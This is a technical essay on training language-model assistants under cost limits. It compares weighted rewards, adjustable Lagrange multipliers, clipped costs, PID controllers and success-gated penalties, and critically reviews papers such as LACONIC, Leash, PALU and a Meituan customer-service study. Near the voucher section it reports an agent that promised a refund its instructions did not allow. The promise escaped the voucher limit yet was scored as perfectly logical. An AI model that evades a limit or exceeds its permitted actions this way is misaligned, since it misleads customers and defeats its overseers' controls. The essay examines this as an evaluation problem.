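Either the best policy uses its whole token allowance on average or the multiplier is zero. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, D uses only 3,000, so loosening the limit would not help and the multiplier is zero. With a limit of 1,000, the multiplier is 0.30, so the best policy must use exactly 1,000 tokens on average.

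These results cover every possible policy, but a developer trains a network of limited size. Paternain and colleagues show that a network that can closely approximate any policy loses little, because the loss is at most proportional to the approximation error. They tested this on a small navigation task where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge 99% of the time. The gap grew as they made the policy coarser, and a very coarse policy couldn't learn the task. They also warn that many networks in the field are too restrictive for the theorem because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A language model should come closer to meeting the theorem's requirement because it assigns a separate probability to every possible next token.

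A bigger worry for assistants is that the theorem assumes a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the environment's probabilities could lie anywhere in a range and the policy must do well in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. Developers face this kind of problem when they want a limit to hold for any plausible population of users, not only in their simulator.

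### Why the right weight can miss the mixture

Suppose a developer solves the dual problem, finds a multiplier of 0.30, and trains a new assistant with the weight fixed at that value. A, C and every mixture of them score 0.35. Training could end at A, which leaves 500 tokens of the allowance unused, or at C, which exceeds the limit by 500. If training did reach an equal mixture, the reward would not keep it there. Adjusting the weight doesn't help, because a slightly lower weight gives C and a slightly higher one gives A.

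Szepesvári calls the contrary belief the "scalarization fallacy". When there is only one reward, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. A method that only maximizes the weighted reward can therefore produce a deterministic policy, even if every deterministic policy solves the constrained problem poorly.

He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses at random with equal probabilities, Alice wins as often with rock every time as with any other strategy. But if she plays rock every time, Bob can switch to paper, so her only safe strategy is to randomise equally too. The multiplier corresponds to Bob. If the assistant always follows C, it exceeds the limit and a higher multiplier would penalise it more. If it always follows A, the multiplier should fall. Only the even mixture leaves 0.30 as the right multiplier.

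Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and two colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021, two years after they proved that the duality gap is zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. If the robot chooses between its two options at random with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

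A weighted sum gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy, including the correct one, earns the same reward, so the reward gives no guidance on what the robot should do.

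Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions to a constrained problem are always among the policies that score highest at the best multiplier. If only one policy scores highest, a fixed weight recovers it. If several tie, the developer still has to find the right one among them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) includes a theorem that weighted sums can find every policy on the frontier if policies may randomise, but ties matter here too. The even mixture of A and C has the highest score at a weight of 0.30, but A and C have the same score, so the weight alone doesn't single out the mixture.

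A developer could build the missing mixture simply by training one assistant at a weight just below 0.30 and another just above it, then assigning each conversation to one of them at random. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a linear program that computes the best mixture of deterministic policies directly, but it requires a full description of the process, which nobody has for conversations with people.

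A single model could also randomise during the conversation. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when such a policy is equivalent to a mixture of simpler ones. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run averages in a finite process, that a policy subject to $K$ limits never has to randomise in more than $K$ states. For an assistant with one limit, that could mean randomising only between answering and asking in its opening message. Language models already choose their words at random, so one model could represent the mixture by opening with a question half the time. However, it is difficult to train a model to do this with a fixed weight.

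It isn't clear how often this problem would be serious in practice. A language model has far more than four possible policies, since it can shorten a reply slightly or ask a question only in doubtful cases. If these options make the frontier curve smoothly, each weight has a single best policy, and the right weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Developers also often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This can break ties in favour of a particular mixture of policies, so that a small change in the weight shifts the proportions gradually. The jump from C to A is most likely where a few questions are useful only together, because asking only some of them then does little for task success.

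### Non-linear scores

A developer who wants B, and doesn't want a mixture, can use a score that isn't a weighted sum. The best-known alternative is *Chebyshev scalarisation*. It starts from an ideal result, measures how far a policy falls short of it on each objective, and counts only the larger weighted shortfall. If the ideal is 100% success with no tokens, the policy should minimise

$$\max\big\{\,1 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[S(\tau)],\;\; v\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)]\,\big\}$$

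where $v$ is the weight per 1,000 tokens. The version that Roijers and colleagues describe adds a very small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls, so that an improvement in either objective always counts for something.

With $v = 0.3$, A has a shortfall of 0.50 and B has 0.38, both because of failures, while C has 0.45 and D has 0.90, both because of tokens. B is therefore the best single policy, and it remains so for any $v$ between about 0.25 and 0.50. Roijers and colleagues cite a result by Perny and Weng that every policy on the frontier is the best for some choice of weights.

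The score is harder to train with, because it applies to averages over many conversations. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from each step, but this score uses a maximum, so the scores of separate steps don't generally add up to the score of their total. Roijers and colleagues give an example with two objectives and an ideal of 3 on each. One step earns 3 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and another step does the opposite. Together the steps reach the ideal, which scores 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03.

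Scoring each conversation separately also changes the result for the assistant. A failed conversation has a shortfall of 1 whatever its length, and a successful one has a shortfall of $v$ times its tokens, as long as this product is below 1. Apart from a constant, this is the success-gated reward from the first section. If every conversation has its policy's average length, the average shortfalls at $v = 0.3$ are 0.575 for A, 0.566 for B and 0.560 for C, so C is now best.

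Non-linear scores are also of little use for reaching B if mixtures are acceptable. At $v = 0.3$, following A in 42% of conversations and C in 58% gives a shortfall of 0.325, smaller than B's 0.38. Roijers and colleagues make the general point that a developer who needs a range of policies has to look beyond the convex hull only if the score is non-linear and randomised policies are unacceptable. Otherwise, the policies that weighted sums find are enough, mixed if necessary.

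In practice, algorithms that rely on scalarisation may not find all the policies they could in theory. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithms in environments with discrete actions and observations and reported that scalarisation functions often fail to approximate the Pareto frontier accurately.

### Are limits more expressive than rewards?

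Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Constrained problems look like counterexamples. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that fixed weights cannot, and Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem includes such constraints.

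On the original problem, no fixed reward can make a coin toss between A and C better than both, because the coin toss's expected reward always lies between theirs. A limit of 1,000 tokens can, because A completes fewer tasks than the coin toss and C exceeds the limit.

The replies mostly change what counts as a reward. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) agree that a fixed reward can't express constrained problems. Reward is still enough, as their title claims, if it can change during training, as it does when the algorithm adjusts a multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues offer a similar remedy themselves. They include the current multiplier in the state, train one policy to maximise the weighted reward at any multiplier, and keep updating the multiplier after training. In the robot example, the policy then switches between sites as the shortfall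 in time at each one grows, so the robot's time averages out correctly even though each temporary policy is wrong on its own.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than trying to confirm or refute it. This seems the most useful way to treat the dispute, because a developer can then ask whether, in a particular case, it is reasonable to prefer a coin toss between two outcomes over getting either one for certain.

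A single limit on an assistant's average token use adds at most a random choice between two policies that a developer could find with weights. This mixture is an improvement only if the limit reflects a real constraint, such as the number of tokens the available servers can produce. If the developer instead considers saving 1,000 tokens worth ten percentage points of success, C scores 0.65 and the even mixture of A and C scores only 0.55, so a limit of 1,000 tokens would make the assistant worse by the developer's own standard.

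The stronger argument for limits is that they are easier to specify. Paternain and colleagues argue that choosing weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because a weight has no simple relation to the behaviour it produces. A developer who wants to limit the assistant to 1,500 tokens per conversation can set that number directly. Any weight between 0.04 and 0.30 would lead to the same assistant, but the developer would have to train several assistants to find that range.

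## Training under a limit with an adjustable multiplier

A developer can set a limit directly, and the standard method then finds the matching multiplier by adjusting it while the policy is learning.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each.
2. The training program measures the batch's average cost, $\bar{C}$.
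3. It rewards each attempt with its success minus the multiplier times its cost, and updates the policy using GRPO or a similar algorithm.
4. It raises the multiplier if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it if the average was below.

With costs measured as a fraction of the limit $L$, the last step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\;\; \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{C}}{L} - 1\right)\right\}$$

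The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier moves. The multiplier never goes below zero because a negative one would reward the assistant for using more tokens.

The table below shows this loop for the four invented policies, with a limit of 1,000 tokens and a step size of 0.08, assuming each round of training finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Average tokens | Change in multiplier |
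|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D | 3,000 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | C | 1,500 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | C | 1,500 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.24 | C | 1,500 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.28 | C | 1,500 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0.32 | A | 500 | −0.04 |
| 7 | 0.28 | C | 1,500 | +0.04 |

From round 5 on, training alternates between C and A. Over many rounds this averages out to the best mixture, but the developer has to release a single policy. Stopping at any round gives either C, which is over the limit, or A, which fails half the time.

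Real training changes the policy gradually, so the jumps are less abrupt, but the multiplier can still overshoot. It rises as long as the average is above the limit, so it peaks just as the average reaches the limit. The penalty then pushes the average lower than it needs to be.

In robotics and control experiments, controllers trained this way have exceeded their limits both during training and at the end of it. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two controllers share a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. Their average constraint cost started at zero, exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 training interactions, then fell back below it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a worse result for a pendulum controller that had to keep safety violations to 1%. The best version saved during training had violations 8% of the time. The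 final version averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across training runs, so some runs must have had violations almost constantly and others hardly any.

### Charging only for tokens above the limit

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to small language models that solve maths problems. Each attempt is a single answer with no user involved, and the limit applies to the answer's length in tokens.

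Training with the standard reward sometimes collapsed. With a limit of 550 tokens, the average answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, and the model's training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The standard reward penalises every token while the multiplier is above zero, even in answers already well within the limit, so if all the sampled answers to a hard problem are wrong, the shortest one gets the highest reward.

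The multiplier's slow adjustment probably makes this worse. At a step size of 0.002, which Liu and colleagues used in several experiments, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.002 per update, even if the answers are empty, so a multiplier of 0.3 would need at least 150 updates to reach zero.

Their solution is a *clipped cost*, which charges only for the tokens above the limit:

$$c(\tau) = \max\left\{\frac{C(\tau)}{L} - 1,\;\; 0\right\}$$

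With a limit of 2,000 tokens, answers of 500 and 1,900 tokens both receive no penalty, while an answer of 3,000 tokens receives a penalty of half the multiplier. The rule for adjusting the multiplier still uses the ordinary average length, so short answers can offset long ones.

Clipping the cost prevented the collapse, but the model trained without clipping also recovered. After 350 steps, both models solved 37.2% of benchmark problems, averaging 576 tokens without clipping and 566 with it. The difference was larger for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model that reasons at length before answering. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, it ended up averaging 3,281 tokens without clipping and 2,119 with it.

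Clipping also changes which policy is best. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and every conversation has its policy's average length, then of the four invented policies, A and B receive no penalty, C's penalty is half the multiplier, and D's is twice the multiplier. B always scores higher than A, and it scores higher than C once the multiplier is above 0.36. B uses exactly 1,000 tokens, so the multiplier then stops changing and training settles on B, which no fixed weight on total tokens could select. B's 62% success rate is three points lower than that of the mixture of A and C, but the developer gets a single policy that meets the limit.

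### The ceiling on the multiplier

If the multiplier grows too large, a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. Liu and colleagues prevent this with a ceiling,

$$\Lambda = \frac{L}{C_{\max} - L}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the longest answer that training allows. In their main experiment the limit was 2,000 tokens and the longest answer about 4,000, which gives a ceiling of 1. The longest correct answer is 100% over the limit, so at the ceiling it loses its whole reward of 1 and scores the same as a wrong answer within the limit. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens still scores 0.5.

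The ceiling can also stop training from meeting the limit. If the limit in the invented example is 1,250 tokens and no conversation can exceed 3,000, the ceiling is 0.71. C is only 20% over the limit, so B doesn't become the better choice until the multiplier passes 0.9. The multiplier stops rising at 0.71, and the assistant keeps using C, 250 tokens over the limit. The convergence proof for LACONIC excludes this case by assuming that a multiplier below the ceiling is enough to meet the limit. It also assumes that average length changes smoothly as the multiplier rises.

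A separate theorem shows that clipping lowers the success rate by at most $L / C_{\max}$ compared with the best policy that meets the limit. Liu and colleagues point out that this guarantees a near-optimal policy when the longest answer is far above the limit. In their main experiment, the longest answer was only twice the limit, so the bound allows a loss of 50 percentage points. DeepScaleR-1.5B solved 51% of the benchmark problems before this training, so the guarantee is of almost no use there.

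The LACONIC paper calls the bound conservative, and a lower ceiling would tighten it. Some of the paper's experiments used a ceiling of 0.3, which would reduce the bound to 0.15 in the main experiment. That is still larger than the accuracy differences found between training methods, so the case for LACONIC depends on its test results.

### How closely LACONIC kept to its limits

The table shows results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, averaged over four maths benchmarks. Efficient-Reasoning, a method by Arora and Zanette, penalises length with a fixed coefficient.

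| Further training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, rewarding accuracy only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Efficient-Reasoning | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| LACONIC, limit 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, limit 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| LACONIC, limit 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, limit 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With a limit of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC produced shorter answers than Efficient-Reasoning and solved three more problems per hundred. On a second model, it solved 44.6% of problems with 2,914 tokens, compared with 43.6% and 4,382 tokens for the fixed penalty.

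But every LACONIC model in the table exceeded its limit on the benchmarks. The model with a limit of 2,000 tokens was 23% over, and the one with a limit of 1,000 was 64% over. Halving the limit reduced the average length by only a third. Liu and colleagues say their method offers "precise, stable controllability", which describes the tests less well than the training runs, where the average stayed close to the limit.

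Part of the explanation is that the benchmarks contain a different mix of problems from the training data. The model with a limit of 2,000 averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 3,976 on the much harder AIME, and the overall average gives each benchmark equal weight. The maximum answer length also rose from about 4,000 tokens in training to about 32,000 in testing. In training, an answer that would have run to 10,000 tokens therefore counted as about 4,000 when checked against the limit. A developer who needs a particular average in deployment would have to train on a similar mix of tasks with the same maximum length, or set a lower limit to compensate.

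The maximum length in training may also account for much of the saving. GRPO with the same maximum and no length penalty cut the average length from 5,176 tokens to 3,484, which is 62% of the reduction that LACONIC achieved with a limit of 2,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues state that LACONIC "preserves or improves" accuracy. This is true of these two models compared with GRPO, but both were slightly more accurate before any further training, by 0.8 and 2.1 points. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, a limit of 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy from GRPO's 55.0% to 52.2% and length from 2,042 tokens to 1,096.

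### Adjustable and fixed multipliers compared

Efficient-Reasoning differs from LACONIC in more than its fixed coefficient, so a fairer comparison fixes the multiplier and keeps everything else the same. Liu and colleagues ran this test with three fixed values. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LEASH*, with one fixed value for each model and limit. Leash is a similar method that also penalizes only tokens above the limit.

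| Model and limit | Multiplier | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 1,000 | Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| | Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| | Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| | Adjustable (LACONIC) | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | Fixed at 0.1 | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| | Adjustable (Leash) | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 73.5% | 15,953 |
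| | Adjustable (Leash) | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | Fixed at 0.2 | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| | Adjustable (Leash) | 70.1% | 12,042 |

LACONIC has the clearest advantage. Its answers were about as short as those of the model trained with a fixed multiplier of 0.05, and it solved five or six more problems in a hundred. Liu and colleagues conclude that adjusting the multiplier is "essential" for stable and controllable length reduction. However, they tested only three fixed values, with none between 0.01 and 0.05, the range in which average length fell from 2,897 tokens to 1,528.

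The result for the smallest multiplier, 0.001, is also odd. Even the longest answer that training allowed would lose only about 0.003 of reward, but the model was 1.6 points less accurate than with no penalty. Either single training runs vary by about that much, or normalising rewards within each group gives tiny penalties too much influence.

The original 1.5-billion-parameter model in the Leash experiments averaged 15,727 tokens and 33.1% accuracy. Leash cut token use by 63% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Its advantage over a fixed multiplier was smaller on the 4-billion-parameter model, and with a limit of 8,000 tokens the two versions performed almost equally.

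Li and colleagues' results include an exception to their claim that the adjustable version did better in all their experiments. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests outside competition maths, the 4-billion-parameter model with a limit of 12,000 was more accurate with the fixed multiplier (71.2% against 70.4%), though its answers were slightly longer. In their text, they mistakenly attribute the fixed version's improvement to the adjustable one.

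It isn't obvious why an adjustable multiplier should produce a better model than a fixed one. Unless several policies tie, training with the multiplier fixed at the value where the adjustable one settles should eventually lead to the same policy. Any advantage must come from how the penalty changes during training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Leash run, the multiplier started at 0.1, peaked at around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. The model was therefore strongly penalized for long answers early on and later trained almost entirely for accuracy. This may work better than applying a moderate penalty throughout.

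The same run also shows that removing the penalty doesn't necessarily undo its effect. The average length in training fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the 4,000-token limit, and stayed there after the multiplier had reached zero. A zero multiplier stops penalising longer answers but doesn't reward them, so answers will lengthen again only if the model produces longer ones in training and they succeed more often. Despite its short answers in training, this model averaged 5,873 tokens on the benchmarks, well over the limit. LACONIC's models also exceeded their limits on the benchmarks.

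The most practical advantage of the adjustable multiplier is that the developer doesn't have to search for a weight. It adds a step size and a ceiling, but these seem to need less careful tuning than a weight. With a limit of 1,500, Liu and colleagues varied the step size tenfold and, in one run, halved the ceiling. Accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%, and average length stayed between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens.

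### Shortening answers subject to an accuracy floor

In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reverse the problem by making answers as short as possible while keeping accuracy above a floor of 80%. In theory, the multiplier then applies to accuracy and rises while accuracy is below the floor. They argue that a gradual multiplier needs too much tuning and too many updates for training language models, so their method, PALU, uses an on/off rule instead.

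Each training question has its own budget, which starts at 16,000 tokens. The model answers the question eight times, and the training program cuts off any answer that reaches the budget. The next time the question comes up, if at least 80% of the previous answers were correct, the program reduces the budget by the difference in length between the longest and median correct answers. Otherwise it restores the full 16,000 tokens.

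Suppose a question has a budget of 6,000 tokens and the model answers it correctly seven times out of eight. If the longest correct answer took 6,000 tokens and the median took 3,500, the new budget is 3,500. If the model then gets only six of eight right, or 75%, the budget goes back to 16,000. The reward contains no length penalty, so the developer doesn't have to choose a weight for one. The model learns to be brief because an answer cut off by the budget earns nothing.

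On five benchmarks, PALU shortened the average answer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 66%, from 10,280 tokens to 3,537. Accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points, from 48.6% to 56.2%, which Gao and colleagues describe as a 15% improvement, relative to the original accuracy. Some of the gain probably comes from 20 passes through 12,000 maths problems, and their main comparison doesn't include a model that had the same training without the shrinking budgets.

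The final accuracy of 56.2% is consistent with the 80% floor because the floor applies to each training question separately. A question that the model usually gets wrong keeps its full budget, so the model is pushed to be brief only on questions it already answers reliably. This would suit an assistant, which would learn to ask the user fewer questions on routine bookings without learning to rush through difficult ones.

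An accuracy floor also helps when the developer doesn't know how short answers could be. Gao and colleagues compared PALU with two methods that aimed for a preset length of 8,000 tokens. On science questions, the smallest model's answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens, so the preset target left little reason to shorten them, while PALU kept reducing its budgets. The developer still has to choose the floor and the size of the cuts. In Gao and colleagues' tests, larger cuts shortened answers faster but reduced accuracy slightly.

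### A limit on vouchers in customer service

LACONIC, Leash and PALU all train models to write a single answer. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), by Gao, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, applies a limit to whole conversations. Its method, InteractCS-RL, trains an agent to handle complaints about cold, damaged or missing food. The agent can keep talking or issue one voucher per conversation, and the limit is a voucher in at most 30% of conversations.

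A language model plays a customer with one of 43 personality profiles and a demand, such as a full refund or just an acknowledgement. At the end, it rates its satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5, according to the published results. The reward for each of the agent's messages combines this rating with a score from another language model, which checks whether the message follows the service guidelines. Issuing a voucher reduces a message's reward by the current value of the multiplier.

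To reduce overshooting, Gao and colleagues adjust the multiplier with a *PID controller*, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Engineers use such controllers to hold a temperature or a speed steady. If $e_k$ is the voucher rate in round $k$ minus the limit, the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

with the result kept between 0 and 5. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ determine how strongly the multiplier responds to the current excess, to the excess accumulated so far, and to the latest change in the excess. Suppose the voucher rate drops from 45% to 40%. It is still 10 points over the limit, which pushes the multiplier up. But it has also fallen by 5 points, which pulls the multiplier down, so the penalty can start to ease before the rate reaches 30%.

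The published formula differs from a textbook PID controller in that it adds the three terms to the old multiplier instead of using them to set the new one directly. The proportional term, which adds a multiple of the current excess in every round, is therefore the ordinary multiplier update. The integral term accumulates the excess a second time, which tends to make overshooting worse. Only the derivative term would reduce overshooting, but the training settings list only two constants, 0.2 and 0.07, and Gao and colleagues credit the improvement to the proportional and integral terms. Their code may differ from the formula. Otherwise, it is hard to see why this controller should be steadier than the ordinary update.

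In their tests, it did come closer to the limit. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter agent that differed in how they penalised vouchers:

- With no penalty, the agent issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations, and average satisfaction was 2.60.
- With a fixed weight, it issued them in 24.6%, and satisfaction was 2.52.
- With the ordinary multiplier update, it issued them in 34.5%.
- With the PID controller, it issued them in 30.8%, and satisfaction was 2.74.

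Gao and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty is too inflexible and suppresses vouchers too much. However, they report only one fixed weight and don't give its value. The voucher rate was more than five points below the limit, which suggests that this weight was too high. A lower weight would probably have produced a rate near 30%, but nobody knows how satisfied the customers would have been at that rate.

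The PID version also exceeded the limit, but only by 0.8 percentage points. The excess was larger with a more cooperative set of simulated customers, when it issued vouchers in 34.6% of conversations. A 14-billion-parameter agent stayed under the limit with both sets of customers, at 27.5% and 28.7%, and its satisfaction scores were above 3.

These differences are small for the size of the test. Each version talked to 80 simulated customers three times, for a total of 240 conversations. The gap between the ordinary update and the PID controller is about nine conversations, and chance alone could move either voucher rate by about six points. Each version was also trained only once, so the three rounds of testing don't show how much the result would vary if the same method trained another agent.

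Another surprising result is that customers were more satisfied with the PID version than with the agent that could give out vouchers freely, since a limit only rules policies out and shouldn't make a better one available. Without a penalty, the agent may have settled too early on handing out vouchers instead of learning to handle complaints well. The difference of 0.14 could also be mostly noise, since the PID version's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the three tests.

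There is better evidence that the controller responds to the limit it is given. Gao and colleagues trained one agent with a 30% limit on its voucher rate and another with a 20% limit. Both agents cut back sharply on vouchers in the first 40 steps and then began to issue more. The agent with the 30% limit levelled off at about 28% without much further penalty. The other reached its limit at around step 60, the multiplier rose steeply again, and the voucher rate settled near 20%.

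The main difficulty for the question of user effort is that a voucher costs the company money but benefits the customer, and an agent reluctant to give one may make the customer work harder. In one published conversation, a customer whose crepe had arrived cold sent a photo, answered a question about timing and then had to ask what could be done before the agent offered a small voucher. In another, a customer who only wanted the restaurant to know about a cold pudding had to write six messages. The results include satisfaction and the quality of the agent's messages, but not how many messages customers had to write.

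A limit on one cost can also lead the agent to incur others. One customer refused a voucher, would not send a photo and demanded a refund. The agent eventually answered, "I will initiate the refund process immediately", although its instructions say it can't issue refunds. The promise didn't count towards the voucher limit, and the conversation got 12 points out of 12 for logic. A developer could use the same algorithm to limit the assistant's questions or the words a user types, but would need to watch for similar evasions, such as an assistant that guesses instead of asking.

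### Limits that the agent can see

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison of fixed and adjustable penalties in multi-step tasks. The researchers trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes requests in simulated everyday apps by writing code. Each attempt has a limit on tokens, tool calls or steps, and at every turn the agent sees its total allowance and how much is left. The limit varies between attempts, so a single agent has to learn to work under both tight and generous limits.

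A limit on overall average spending would let an agent overspend when its allowance was tight and compensate when the allowance was generous. Lamb and colleagues therefore keep a separate multiplier for each size of allowance, and adjust it according to how often the agent overspends rather than how much it spends on average.

They tested two rewards with adjustable multipliers. The first, Rate, subtracts the multiplier from the score of any attempt that exceeds its allowance. They capped the multiplier at 1 so that a success that exceeds its allowance never scores below a failure that stays within it. The second, Dual, combines an adjustable penalty for any excess with a penalty that grows with the size of the excess according to a fixed rule. Each penalty can subtract at most 0.5.

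None of the eleven training objectives they compared was best on every measure. Averaged over the allowances, Dual came closest to the best method's rate of success within the allowance. But a fixed penalty that rises along an S-shaped curve once the agent exceeds its allowance ranked first at individual allowances most often. The agents that kept to their allowances most reliably generally came from an even simpler rule, which gives a reward of −1 to any attempt that goes over, whether or not it succeeds. This rule scores a failure within the allowance higher than a success outside it, which LACONIC's ceiling is meant to prevent.

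These results suggest that an adjustable multiplier isn't essential. Under the same training procedure, well-designed fixed penalties were competitive with adjustable ones. The strongest methods of both kinds did much better than training on success alone, even though agents trained that way could also see their allowances. However, the tasks don't involve a user, so the only resources counted are the agent's own tokens, tool calls and steps.

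## Penalising length or turns only when the task succeeds

Subtracting a penalty from every conversation's score can mean that the best policy on a hard task is to give up. Suppose a thorough assistant succeeds at a task 10% of the time and uses 3,000 tokens, while a quick one succeeds 2% of the time and uses 500. The table shows the scores for both, and for an assistant that gives up at once, with a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens.

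| Policy | Success rate | Tokens | Score with subtraction | Score with a success gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10% | 3,000 | −0.05 | 0.085 |
| Quick | 2% | 500 | −0.005 | 0.0195 |
| Gives up at once | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With subtraction, giving up scores highest and the thorough policy lowest. The success gate reverses this order because the assistant can earn reward only by succeeding. The thorough policy ranks first under subtraction only at weights below 0.032, but under the gate it ranks first at any weight up to about 0.28. The difference matters most early in training, when an assistant fails at most tasks and might learn to stop trying before it learns how to succeed.

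The gate works by making tokens cheaper on hard tasks. If successes and failures are equally long, a change that raises the success rate from $S$ by $\Delta S$, and the average length by $\Delta C$ to $C'$, improves the gated score when

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} > \frac{w\,\Delta C}{1 - w\,C'}$$

When the length penalty applies only to successes, a longer conversation must raise the success rate by a certain proportion to increase the reward, whereas a penalty subtracted from every attempt requires a certain number of percentage points. Suppose a change lengthens conversations from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, with a penalty weight of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. The subtracted penalty requires five more percentage points of success on any task. The gated penalty also requires five points if the assistant already succeeds 90% of the time, but only about a tenth of a point if it succeeds 2% of the time.

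The gate also makes it possible to select policy B, the one-question assistant, which no fixed weight on total tokens could select. At a weight of 0.315 per 1,000 tokens, B's gated score is 0.425, compared with 0.422 for C and 0.421 for A. But B scores highest only at weights between about 0.310 and 0.324, a range too narrow to be much use.

### What counts as a long success

Even when only successes are penalised, a fixed weight gives 3,000 tokens the same penalty whether the task needed 500 or 2,900, so several methods compare the length of each success with that of other successes on the same task. One is Arora and Zanette's Efficient-Reasoning, which LACONIC outperformed in the tests described earlier. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), it penalises only correct answers, by an amount that depends on how far their length is from the average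 for correct answers to the same problem.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, use the cheapest success as the standard. They train agents that search the web to answer research questions, and multiply the success reward by two efficiency factors:

$$R(\tau) = S(\tau)\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{\delta}}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{\rho}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction by which a run's tool calls exceed those of the successful run with the fewest, and $\rho$ is the same fraction for tokens. A successful run that matches the minimum for both keeps its full reward of 1. One with twice as many tool calls earns 0.54, and one with twice as many of both earns 0.29.

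The table compares a 30-billion-parameter model trained with and without the efficiency factors on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Tool calls without | Tool calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 78.0% | 77.0% | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| BrowseComp | 33.9% | 32.8% | 74.1 | 47.2 |
| GAIA | 64.1% | 69.9% | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| HLE | 28.3% | 27.8% | 31.1 | 19.5 |

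The factors cut tool calls by 21–37%. Accuracy fell by about a point or less on three of the sets and rose by nearly six points on GAIA.

Xie and colleagues also tried removing the gate. Accuracy on GAIA dropped to 13.6%, and the agent almost stopped searching, averaging 0.07 tool calls per question. They conclude that the gate is necessary, but the test is limited evidence for this, because removing the success term from a product leaves a reward for efficiency alone, which nobody would expect to produce a good researcher. A comparison with a subtracted penalty would have been a more informative test of the gate.

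A single run is also a weak standard because it may guess the right answer without searching. The lowest number of tool calls is then zero, and the published formula divides by a constant of about 0.00000001. Every success that used a tool gets a reward of practically zero, as if it had failed.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, avoid this by comparing each success with all the others in its group. Their agents act in simulated environments, and a successful run $i$ that takes $T_i$ steps earns

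$$R_i = S_i + \frac{b}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{1}{1+(T_i/T_j)^{10}}$$

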